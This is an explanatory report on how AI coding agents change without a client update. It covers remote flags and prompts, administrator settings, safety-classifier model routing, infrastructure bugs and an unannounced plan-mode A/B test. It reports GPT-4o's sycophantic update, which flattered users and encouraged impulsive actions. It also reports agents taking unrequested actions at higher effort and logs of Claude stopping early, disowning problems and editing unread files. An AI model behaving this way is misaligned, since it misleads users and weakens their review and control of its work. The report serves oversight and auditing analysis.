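Gemini CLI's prompt text is in the program. Barbaste and colleagues found one set of passages for modern models and another for older ones. The program also chooses a Gemini model for each request, sometimes with a classifier, so the model can change during a session without any change to the prompt or the flags. Google announced that Antigravity CLI would replace Gemini CLI for unpaid and Google One users on 18 June, so findings about Gemini CLI's code may not apply to them.

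Vibe ships its prompts as files in its package, and the flag service GrowthBook selects which variant a user gets. An outsider can read the variants in advance without knowing which one a particular user has. Codex gives OpenAI more freedom, because its server can send instructions that have never been in any release.

Some community-built agents rely on data from a third party. Hermes takes its descriptions of more than 3,800 models from models.dev, a shared registry. OpenCode uses the same registry, and a field in it can cause OpenCode to install support for a new model provider while running. Someone other than the user or the agent's developer can therefore change how these agents work. At the other extreme, the research program mini-SWE-agent keeps its prompt in a local configuration file and fills it in once, when the session starts.

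### Settings that an employer sends through the vendor

Like Claude Code, Codex can take settings that an employer's administrator sends through the vendor's server. OpenAI has offered this to companies on ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans. The administrator writes a file of requirements on OpenAI's website, and Codex fetches it when an employee signs in. Users can't override these requirements, which, according to OpenAI, can limit when Codex may skip approval, how much of the machine it can write to, whether it can search the live web and which outside tools it can connect to. The requirements can also fix the values of feature flags.

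An administrator can set different requirements for different groups of employees. If someone belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching set and doesn't fill gaps from the second. For example, a company might limit one group to read-only access and require another to approve actions. If the read-only group comes first, an employee in both gets the read-only limit but not the approval rule.

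OpenAI's documentation and Codex's code differ on what happens when the fetch fails. As of June 2026, the documentation said that Codex uses a valid saved copy if it has one, tries the server if it doesn't, and continues without the administrator's requirements if both fail. A comment in one version of the source code instead describes Codex refusing to load its configuration for these accounts. The difference is serious for a company that depends on the requirements, because under the documented design a network fault on a new machine can remove them. OpenAI may have changed the design between the two versions. An administrator can test the installed version by blocking the connection on a machine with no saved copy and starting Codex.

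Administrators can also rewrite part of the policy for Codex's automatic reviewer, a model that rules on approval requests in place of the user. According to *cloud requirements*, the description of a code change, OpenAI chose administrators' requirements over other ways to deliver a policy, such as the model list and the flag service Statsig, because they allow quick updates while the default policy stays in the program. Outsiders can read the default policy in the open code, but not the changes that a particular company has made.

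Access to models also depends on the administrator and on how the user signs in. According to a guide to Codex by Crosley, the GPT-6.2 models launched on 17 November 2026 but stay off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces until an administrator enables them. A month earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.5 from Codex for people who sign in with ChatGPT, but people who use API keys kept it. A test of "Codex with the default model" could therefore use different models at two workplaces, and a researcher who signs in with ChatGPT could no longer repeat an old GPT-5.5 test by installing an old version of Codex.

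Anthropic significantly changed Claude Code's version of this service for Team and Enterprise customers in the autumn. Claude Code used to show the developer a dialog before it applied the more sensitive settings. As of August, Anthropic's *managed settings* listed these as including environment variables and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as before each edit. A new hook took effect only after the developer accepted it in an interactive session, while less sensitive changes applied at the next routine check. But in sessions that ran through an editor extension or the Agent SDK, even the sensitive changes applied for the current run.

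On 31 October 2026 Anthropic removed the approval prompt for settings that Claude Code fetches from Anthropic's server for Team and Enterprise logins. The same release made Claude Code refuse any stored copy of those settings that it can't verify. The day before, Anthropic had made Claude's file tools ask before editing the stored copy.

The dialog had never given employees much choice. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)*, as it stood in April, Claude Code closed if the user rejected the settings, and scripted runs skipped the dialog. But the dialog did tell developers that something was about to change on their machines. A company has good reasons to want its security rules to take effect without waiting for each developer to click, but an intruder who took over an administrator's account could now add a command to every connected developer's machine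 without any of them seeing a prompt. The new verification wouldn't help, because the settings would come from the right server.

A developer can still use the `/permissions` command to see the permission rules in force. According to the April documentation, organisations could also get an audit log of changes to their settings, but neither record is public. The public release notes for 31 October record the removal of the approval step, but only people inside a company can find out which settings its administrator has sent since then.

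A company can also choose what happens if the settings don't arrive. According to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a comparison by the security firm PromptArmor, the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` option makes Claude Code exit unless it can fetch fresh settings at startup. If the option is off, Claude Code starts without waiting for them. Since 3 November, the desktop app's Code tab has shown a notice while an organisation's settings haven't loaded.

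### Why open code isn't enough

The source code of an open client shows which switches exist and what each value does, but not which values the server sends. To learn Gemini CLI's current masking threshold, for example, an outsider would need to see what the experiments service returns for a given account. The rules for who gets which value can also stay on the server, so even reading all of the client's code may not reveal whether a change has reached 1% of users or all of them.

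Codex's bundled model list is a partial exception, since each release preserves one copy of text that otherwise comes from the server. But if OpenAI changed an instruction after one release and restored it before the next, the two bundled copies would be identical, and an archive of the prompts in each release would miss the change.

Open code still lets an outsider rule out some kinds of server control for a given version. If no path in the client leads from a server value to the approval check, the server can't switch off that check through a flag. It could still influence what the agent asks to do, through the instructions or the model. For a closed program, an outsider has to rely on the vendor's documentation or reverse-engineer the program even to learn which flags exist.

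In the table, "documented" means that the vendor describes the mechanism, "visible in source" means that the evidence is in the client's code, and "unknown" means that the evidence above doesn't settle the question. The comparison doesn't cover GitHub Copilot, Cursor or ChatGPT's agent, so "not checked" is not evidence about what they load or what their makers disclose.

| Agent | Remote flag | Remote prompt | Remote check | Administrator's settings |
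|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Documented | Unknown | Documented | Documented |
| Codex | Visible in source, as values in the model list | Visible in source | Unknown | Documented |
| Gemini CLI | Visible in source | Unknown; the source shows a prompt built into the program | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mistral Vibe | Visible in source | Unknown; the source shows a flag choosing between bundled prompts | Not checked | Not checked |
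| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Cursor | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| ChatGPT's agent | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

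## How can an agent change when its installed version does not?

A flag or a fetched prompt passes through the program on the user's machine, so an outsider may be able to find it there. A vendor can also change what happens after a request leaves the machine. It can attach an existing model name to a newer model, send some requests to a different model, edit a prompt that exists only on its own servers, or run the right model on faulty machines. These model-side changes leave the installed program identical.

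Such changes matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent's model decides which files to read, which commands to request, when to stop and when to ask a question. The harness's permission checks stay the same, so Claude Code in Manual mode will still ask the user about commands requested by a different model.

### A name that moves to a newer model

Many people choose a model in Claude Code by a short name such as `opus`. In August 2025, that name meant Opus 4.1, according to Anthropic's *Available models*. By early November 2026, it meant Opus 5.5 on a direct connection to Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*.

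In Claude Code this route is less hidden than it sounds, because which model each name refers to depends on the client version. Anthropic publishes a table of the changes. `opus` switched to Opus 5 in version 2.1.219 and to Opus 5.5 in 2.1.280, while older versions keep the older meaning. An auditor can date these changes from version numbers, but only for one provider at a time. In early November, `sonnet` meant Sonnet 5.5 on a direct connection, Sonnet 4.6 on Claude Platform on AWS and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock.

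When a user hasn't chosen a model, the version number is a less reliable guide to which one is running. An Enterprise administrator can, without a new release, set a default model that Claude Code reads at startup, or ban a model, with the ban applying to new requests within about a minute.

An agent's model can change even when the user chose it explicitly. According to its release notes for 9 November 2026, Anthropic moved saved choices of Fable 5.1 to the name `fable`, which from that day referred to Fable 5.2. Pro and Max subscribers moved at once, and Team and Enterprise users moved when their organisation allowed it. Two people who had picked the same model and installed the same release could therefore switch to Fable 5.2 on different days.

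A newer model may also need less direction from the user, and so may well ask fewer questions. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes Opus 4.7 as able to reason through ambiguous tasks "with less direction", although this is a product announcement and not a measurement. The move to Opus 5.5 also lowered the default effort level, which sets how much work the model puts into a request, from high to medium. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 at medium does at least as well on its coding tests as Opus 5 at high, but a user who had typed `opus` all along got the new model and the lower effort level at the same time.

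Vendors can also replace the model behind a name without touching the client, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025.

### Requests that go to a different model

On 12 February 2026, a Codex subscriber noticed that the agent had become much slower that afternoon and felt different to work with. The subscriber turned on Codex's detailed logs and posted an extract on Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The selected model was GPT-5.3-Codex, but according to the log, GPT-5.2 had answered.

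The likely cause was a safety measure. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes automated classifiers that look for signs of suspicious cyber activity, and warns that they may affect developers doing legitimate security work. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a flagged request is sent in full to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks, and repeated flags can send every request from the account there. Vaughan cites dozens of GitHub reports of ordinary development work setting off the classifier.

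OpenAI introduced the model switch before Codex had a warning for it. A notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* gave users instructions for regaining access by verifying their identity, but alerts inside Codex were still only planned, according to the notice. By the end of April, Vaughan described both a notice in the product and the model's name in the logs. Until then, users had to spot a change in speed or manner and know where to look. The same thread quotes OpenAI as saying that flagged API requests return an error, so someone testing through the API would have seen different behavior.

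Something similar had happened with ChatGPT the previous autumn. According to lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, users reported on 27 September 2025 that technical data from their sessions named a model they hadn't chosen, `gpt-5-chat-safety`. OpenAI had written on 2 September about routing conversations that showed "acute distress", but hadn't connected that post to this model. On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The system could switch models for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that users couldn't turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened.

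The users who reported the switching were right in both cases, and OpenAI gave safety as its reason. Neither case shows how routing changes what an agent does. One plausible effect in Codex is a mismatch between the model and its instructions. Codex uses model-specific instructions, so if OpenAI's server replaces the model after Codex has assembled the request, the replacement works from instructions written for another model.

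Anthropic's recent models have a comparable mechanism, and Anthropic tells users more about it. Safety classifiers check requests to the Fable models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Code usually reruns it on a less capable model. For example, a request to Opus 5.5 goes to Opus 4.8 if flagged for cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if flagged for biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automatic switching is on by default, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

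The classifiers also scan files, search results and memory, so text that somebody else wrote can change which model handles a request. In Claude Code, the first request of a session already contains project instructions and the state of the git repository. A repository with security or biology material can therefore trigger the switch before the user has asked for anything unusual. Anthropic says it keeps adjusting the classifiers and considers how much it trusts an account, so whether the same repository triggers a switch could vary between users and over time.

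After switching models, the agent may run with settings that no new session would start with. Opus 5.5 starts at medium effort and Opus 4.8 at high, but a session that falls back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 stays at medium. Anyone comparing that session with an ordinary Opus 4.8 session would be comparing runs at different effort levels.

By default, when a subagent working on part of a task for the main agent is flagged, only the subagent switches models. Since 4 November, if the user has asked to approve every switch, the subagent fails instead, and the main agent has to decide what to do with the unfinished work. Two days later, Anthropic changed the main agent's instructions for this case. It should now retry with a narrower prompt or tell the user, and not do the work itself. This change directly affects what an agent does without asking. It appears in the notes for a numbered release,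 but the classifier that flags subagents can change without a release.

Developers who use Anthropic's API have to turn on fallback, which retries a refused request with another model. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes this retry as happening on the server. A researcher can learn that another model answered, but according to the documentation for Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the API doesn't report which category of refusal led to the fallback.

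In April 2026, InfoQ reported that Reddit users had complained that Claude Code gave subtasks to Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, more often than they expected, and that only detailed logging showed it. The evidence is users' reports, and they describe delegation rather than a safety fallback. The practical effect is the same for an unattended script, where nobody is watching for a drop in quality between steps.

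### A prompt that exists only on the server

The Codex client contains a copy of the agent's instructions, but OpenAI's server can replace them. xAI's chatbot Grok also answers posts on the social network X, and people who use it there don't install any software that contains its prompt.

According to an xAI statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), somebody at the company changed that prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. For several hours, Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions and that it was users who noticed them. Grok had also briefly censored some sources in February, which xAI blamed on another unauthorised change, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses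 Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

The May change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised tighter checks, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub. Publishing the prompts helps reveal changes that the company knows about, but an employee who can bypass review could presumably change the live prompt without updating the published copy.

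Grok's case is the clearest evidence here that a server-side prompt can make a system do something no user requested. Grok only wrote text, but an altered prompt in a coding agent could just as easily include instructions to commit its work or stop asking questions.

### Faults in the machines that run the model

In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers, though Anthropic had changed nothing on purpose. One bug sent requests to the wrong kind of server, one corrupted the model's output, and one affected how the model chose its next word when it ran on Google's specialised chips.

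According to Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, Anthropic ran separate servers for requests with very long contexts of up to a million tokens, and the routing bug sent ordinary requests to them. The routing was also "sticky", so a session that had gone to the wrong server tended to keep going there.

According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Because of the sticky routing, these percentages don't show what a typical user experienced. Some people got one bad answer after another while most got none, so the two groups could honestly contradict each other online.

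A changelog could mislead an auditor here. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a notice in which Anthropic dated the first bug from 5 August to 4 September, with a growing impact from 29 August. Claude Code also had a release on 29 August, and its release notes list only one change, a check on the syntax of permission rules. An auditor who matched complaints to releases by date might have blamed that release, which did not cause the bug.

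According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the second bug on 12 September, a week after the end date it had given for that bug. In its full technical account on 17 September, Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*). Readers who believed this could rule out that explanation, but they had no way to check it from outside.

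These accounts are evidence of worse answers, but none of them measures the effect on agents, so what follows is inference. Corrupted output could plausibly break a tool call or put a wrong character in a command. A model on the wrong server might give up sooner or choose worse tools.

### The April 2026 post-mortem

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users said the model had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code. The changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. They did not affect the API or the machines that run the models.

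| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Channel | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A value that Claude Code sends with each request | Default raised again; Anthropic names no version |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | An instruction that Claude Code adds to its API requests | Fixed in version 2.1.101 |
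| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Claude Code's system prompt | Removed in version 2.1.116 |

By this account, none of the three was a change to the model. The model seemed weaker to users because Claude Code was sending it different requests. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, likewise blamed the harness rather than the models. A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in those weeks would have found nothing wrong.

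Anthropic made medium effort the default for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code after finding that the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, which Anthropic then considered a good trade. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog, and most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic added notices at startup and a visible effort control. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

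When Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described the dialog on Hacker News (as bcherny), one user replied that he had learned of the change only after his results collapsed and he had lost about a day's work. Cherny dated the new default to 3 March, while the post-mortem dates it to 4 March. It is unclear from either account whether the change came in a new release or through a value sent from the server, so it is the only one of the three changes that could have reached users without an update.

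Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation, including the reasons for its edits, so that the model can use it later. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long pause the cache expires, and the server has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic therefore decided to drop old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour.

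From the first long pause until the program closed, the code instead made the API discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every request. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind the current step. It kept working with less and less record of its intentions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The requests also kept missing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their usage limits faster than expected.

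This bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a tester who started every run in a fresh session would never have seen it. Real users encountered it often. Willison counted 11 open sessions and estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones.

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in the 20 April release.

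InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who still found brevity instructions in the prompt after that date and got better output from a script that countered them. InfoQ treats the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script targeted five different habits at once.

#### Why it looked like one decline

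The three changes overlapped only in part, and each affected a different group of users. For example, an Opus 4.6 user who kept the default effort and worked in short sessions would have had worse results from 4 March to 7 April. Another who had already set effort to high but left sessions open overnight would have had trouble from 26 March to 10 April. Neither would then have had any of the three problems until the brevity instruction arrived on 16 April. Together, their complaints would look like one long, uneven decline from early March onward. Anthropic says the early reports were also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback.

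Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the reasoning bug at first because of two unrelated experiments. One was an internal server-side experiment with message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public build. The faulty code had already passed human and automated review, several kinds of test and daily use by employees. Even with full access to the code, staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An outsider's failure to reproduce a reported change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

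Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build, to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever the system prompt changes, and to introduce risky changes gradually. Such staged rollouts protect users, but they make it harder for outsiders to trace the product's history.

### Worse answers and unrequested actions

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns quality, such as a lower test score, a forgotten decision or a false claim. Little of it covers whether an agent does things its user didn't ask for, and a weaker model isn't necessarily more likely to do so.

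Effort is the best link between the two. In Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) explains that effort controls how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. An Anthropic training page lists work that expands beyond the request as a symptom of too much effort. In tests on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that Claude checked more of its own work at higher effort levels but also "made more choices on its own".

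Anthropic ran those tests on later models. If the older models behaved the same way, lowering the default in March 2026 made Claude Code less thorough and less likely to take unrequested actions, and reversing the change in April had the opposite effect. But Anthropic published no count of unrequested actions for those weeks.

One heavy user's logs come closer to such a count. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, had Claude analyse 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code sessions between January and April. (*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik and the accompanying GitHub complaint to Stella Laurenzo.) Claude read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A script meant to catch Claude stopping early,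 disowning problems or asking for needless permission fired 173 times in 17 days, having never fired before, according to the analysis.

The zero is weak evidence because the user wrote the script in response to the behaviour it was meant to catch. The analysis also breaks the 173 into categories that add up to only 149. The user's workload had changed too, from at most three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, on more projects. Cherny objected that part of the analysis relied on stored reasoning, which a display setting had begun to hide without reducing the reasoning itself. That objection doesn't apply to the counts of reads and edits.

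InfoQ finds the reported symptoms close to Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit poorly. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the default effort changed. Cherny named an earlier possible cause, which was that Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. But that change came too late to explain the drop from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, which suggests that the ratio depends heavily on what the user is doing.

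Taken at face value, the logs show that the agent asked for permission more often and read less before editing. An auditor who measured caution by how often the agent checks with its user would have recorded an improvement in March, even though a third of the agent's edits were to files it hadn't read.

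## Is it acceptable to A/B test how an agent works?

In the same weeks of March 2026, an experiment on some Claude Code subscribers also shortened the plan that Claude writes for the user to approve before work begins. Anthropic did not tell the subscribers about the experiment, although it had explained its lower effort default in a dialog.

### The plan-mode experiment

In Claude Code's optional plan mode, Claude studies the project and proposes a plan, which the user accepts or rejects. Ronacher (2025) found that this mode is mostly prompting. Claude Code adds instructions for writing a plan, and Claude saves the plan to a file, then reads it back and works from it when it leaves plan mode. The plan therefore informs the user's decision and guides Claude's work, and Anthropic can change the plans Claude writes by editing a few lines of prompt.

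On 13 March, ramoz (2026), a developer building a tool for displaying plans, complained in *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow* that Claude's plans had shrunk from explained proposals to terse bullet points. The developer had found a test called `tengu_pewter_ledger` in the installed program. ramoz later softened the post and removed details, but some of those details remain in a secondhand article, *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, and in a programmer's comment in *source dump of claude code*, a third party's copy of leaked source code.

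Both list the same four groups: a control group with the ordinary instructions, and `trim`, `cut` and `cap`, which had increasingly strict ones. According to the article, `cap` limited plans to 40 lines and banned background sections and prose paragraphs. If a plan was still too long, Claude was to "delete prose, not file paths". At 80 characters a line, 40 lines come to 3,200 characters. According to the code comment, the median plan under the ordinary instructions had 4,906 characters, and one in ten had more than 11,617.

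The Anthropic engineer who ran the test replied in a public discussion that ramoz quotes. The engineer hypothesized that shorter plans would make people hit their usage limits less often while their work turned out about as well. ramoz and a few thousand others were in the strictest group. The engineer wrote that early results "aren't showing much impact on rate limits" and that the experiment was over.

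The secondhand article suggests a less flattering motive, that Anthropic wanted to see whether users would approve shorter plans faster. Claude Code did record whether each user accepted the plan. But the code comment lists average session cost as the main measure, which fits the engineer's account much better, since cost and usage limits both depend heavily on how much the model writes.

### What a shorter plan does to review

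Anthropic treats the plan as a control on the agent. An Anthropic course teaches that Claude cannot edit files until the engineer accepts the plan, and that a log records who accepted it. Anthropic's documentation recommends plan mode to stop Claude from solving the wrong problem. Some developers build their whole routine around the plan. Tane (2026) writes in *How I Use Claude Code* that he never lets Claude write code before he has approved a written plan.

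People also seem to take this review seriously, since they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

A shorter plan isn't necessarily worse for this purpose. The sample plan in Anthropic's course has eleven lines of text, well under the cap, and covers the files to change, the order of work, one risk and the tests that will prove the result. A busy reviewer may well read 40 lines more carefully than 200. The ban on background is more worrying. A reviewer can see from a list of file paths what Claude will change but not why it chose that approach, and a mistaken reason can be easier to spot than a wrong file.

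Anthropic's measures could not have shown which effect was larger. The code comment lists a main measure and three guardrails, which are measures that should not get worse while the main one improves.

| Measure | Role | How a poor plan could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per session | Main measure | Raises it if the work has to be redone |
| Share of "bad" feedback | Guardrail | Raises it if the user notices and complains |
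| Requests per session | Guardrail | Raises it if the user has to correct the work |
| Tool errors | Guardrail | Raises it if Claude lacks information it needs |
| Acceptance or rejection of the plan | Recorded | Could move it either way |

The rejection rate is especially hard to interpret. Before the test, users rejected 20% of plans under 2,000 characters and 50% of those over 20,000. Long plans may come from harder tasks, contain more to object to, or annoy people. If the cap had lowered the rate, Anthropic couldn't have told from the rate alone whether plans had improved or users had lost the information they needed to object.

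None of these measures counts bad plans that a user approved without ever noticing the problem. Requests per session comes closest, because the engineer expected overly thin plans to cause more rounds of correction, but it still depends on the user finding the fault later.

Measuring only the finished work can make planning look like a waste. In *is plan mode worth it?*, a benchmark by the cloud-computing company Runpod, Claude Code did 22 programming tasks five times in each of three modes. Planning first cost more, took longer and didn't improve accuracy. On one task, the score rose from 95 to 97 while the cost doubled from $1.47 to $2.99. These may be good reasons to skip planning when nobody will read the plan. But a benchmark of finished work doesn't count the benefit of a developer reading the plan, seeing that Claude has misunderstood the job and stopping it.

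Anthropic could directly test how useful the plan is for review. As in its later study of permission prompts, it could hire testers, plant a mistake in a long and a short version of the same plan, and see which version helps people catch it. Unlike ramoz, the testers would also have agreed to take part in a study.

### The case against the experiment

ramoz complains about the length of the plans, but the stronger point is that users who see worse results can't tell whether the cause is the model, a product change or their experiment group. In March, a subscriber in the strictest group could also have had the lower effort default, with no way to separate the effects of the two. Anthropic's April post-mortem doesn't list the experiment among its three causes.

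A/B tests also make comparisons less reliable. Two developers on one team could get different plans from the same version of an agent and reach opposite conclusions about whether their company should pay for it. Even a small test can affect many teams. If the strictest group had held 1% of accounts, a team of ten would have had a 9.6% chance of having at least one account in it (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). A researcher using a single account to compare Claude Code with another agent would usually have been outside the test, but couldn't have known that.

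According to the secondhand article, users could not opt out of the experiment. By September they could do so indirectly, by turning off flag fetching with `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK`, a variable that Anthropic documented. In the leaked code, the experiment's flag defaults to the ordinary plan. But users would first have to suspect that an experiment was running, and they would lose the other features that depend on flags.

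### The case for it

The best defence is that the engineer's idea, like most ideas companies test, didn't work. A few thousand people had the shortest plans for a while, Anthropic saw little benefit, and the engineer ended the test instead of shortening everyone's plans.

A month later, Anthropic's instruction to be brief lowered coding quality despite passing weeks of internal testing. A small live experiment would at least have affected fewer people, whether or not it revealed the cause.

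Telling users about a test can also bias its results. People who know that the agent is giving them shorter plans may look harder for faults or blame the new format for an unrelated failure, so their ratings would partly reflect the announcement.

A test limited to a small group can still harm users outside it, who may lose trust in a product as soon as they learn that unannounced tests take place. In April 2026, Willison wrote about an apparent test of raising the minimum price of Claude Code from $20 to $100 a month. He argued that even if Anthropic dropped the idea, it had already scared many people who relied on the product. He had also spent an hour trying to work out what was going on.

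### Where the two sides really differ

We can sort these arguments using four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for medical ethics: respecting people's autonomy, treating them fairly, avoiding harming them, and doing them good. Ethicists have since applied these principles to A/B tests.

The sides disagree little about fairness. Random assignment gives every eligible user the same chance of getting the worse version. Medical researchers also require genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, a condition known as equipoise. Applied literally, this requirement would rule out many A/B tests, because companies usually test changes they expect to be improvements. A milder rule forbids assigning people to a version that clear evidence already shows is worse. According to the engineer, the plan test met that rule.

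The experiment also had a plausible benefit for users, who dislike running into their limits. Anthropic published no results that would show whether it harmed them. ramoz's account describes one person's experience and includes no numbers.

The remaining issue is autonomy, on which people do disagree. Subscribers accept terms of service, but few people read them, and accepting them doesn't tell anyone about a particular test. Facebook had the same kind of consent when it showed some people fewer positive posts for a week, in an experiment published in 2014. Those people then used about 0.1% fewer positive words in their own posts. The effect was tiny, but that did not answer the objection that Facebook had tried to alter people's moods without asking them.

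Changing plan mode calls for consent more than changing most software features does, because people use plan mode to control the agent. Testing two prompts that are both meant to give the reviewer a clearer plan would serve that purpose. The March test was instead meant to make sessions cheaper, with less informative plans as an accepted risk. The person relying on the plan seems the right one to decide whether to make that trade, just as a company, not its supplier, decides how closely to inspect deliveries.

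The objection about bias doesn't rule out asking for consent. In many medical trials, patients know they are in a trial but not which treatment they get. Anthropic could similarly tell users that it tests the format of plans and let them decline, without saying who has which version. People who decline may differ from those who stay, so the results might not apply to everyone, but the comparison would still be between randomly assigned groups. Users would probably guess their group once they saw a 40-line plan, so some bias would remain.

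In April, Boris Cherny, writing as bcherny, announced that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Team and Enterprise users, who could change it with a command or in their settings. Hallie explained that effort also affects how many steps Claude takes before it checks back with the user, so the test was also relevant to oversight. This example shows that notice and a simple way to decline are practical, and they seem like a reasonable minimum for an experiment on the step where people review an agent's work. Requiring them for every menu change would be hard to justify.

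### Do staged rollouts protect users?

After the failures of that spring, Anthropic promised "soak periods, a broader eval suite, and gradual rollouts" for any change that might make Claude less capable. During a soak period, a change runs in limited use for a while before wider release. A fault caught while only 5% of users have the change doesn't reach the other 95%.

A staged rollout limits how many users a fault reaches only if the vendor notices the fault before the next stage begins. If that takes three days, a vendor that holds a change at 5% of users for a week exposes only that 5%, while one that goes from 5% to everybody in two days exposes all its users. The vendor also has to measure something the fault affects, or it could hold the change at 5% for a month without noticing the fault.

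OpenAI ran into both problems in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests before launch looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the basis of the positive test results.

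OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The stages of the release went by too quickly to protect many people. Because OpenAI controlled the server, it could spread the fault in two days and also start repairs within hours of recognising it.

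A slower rollout might not have helped much, because the A/B test used the wrong measures. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this may have helped make the model sycophantic. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of signal that may have contributed to the problem. People often enjoy flattery, so a model can do well on such a test because it flatters them. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

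Approval of plans could mislead Anthropic in the same way. A plan that leaves out its doubtful assumptions may be easier to accept, and a company that rewarded acceptance would get more plans like it. In the March experiment, Anthropic wisely recorded acceptance without making it the goal.

Small test groups limit rare harms but can also hide them, so a clean result from a small test is good evidence only against common problems. Suppose that shorter plans caused one serious mistake for every 10,000 plans a user approved. A test group that approved 5,000 plans would have a 61% chance of showing no such mistake. The code comment gives a two-week baseline of 26.3 million, presumably plans. If users approved 61% of those, the same rate across all users would mean about 1,600 serious mistakes every two weeks.

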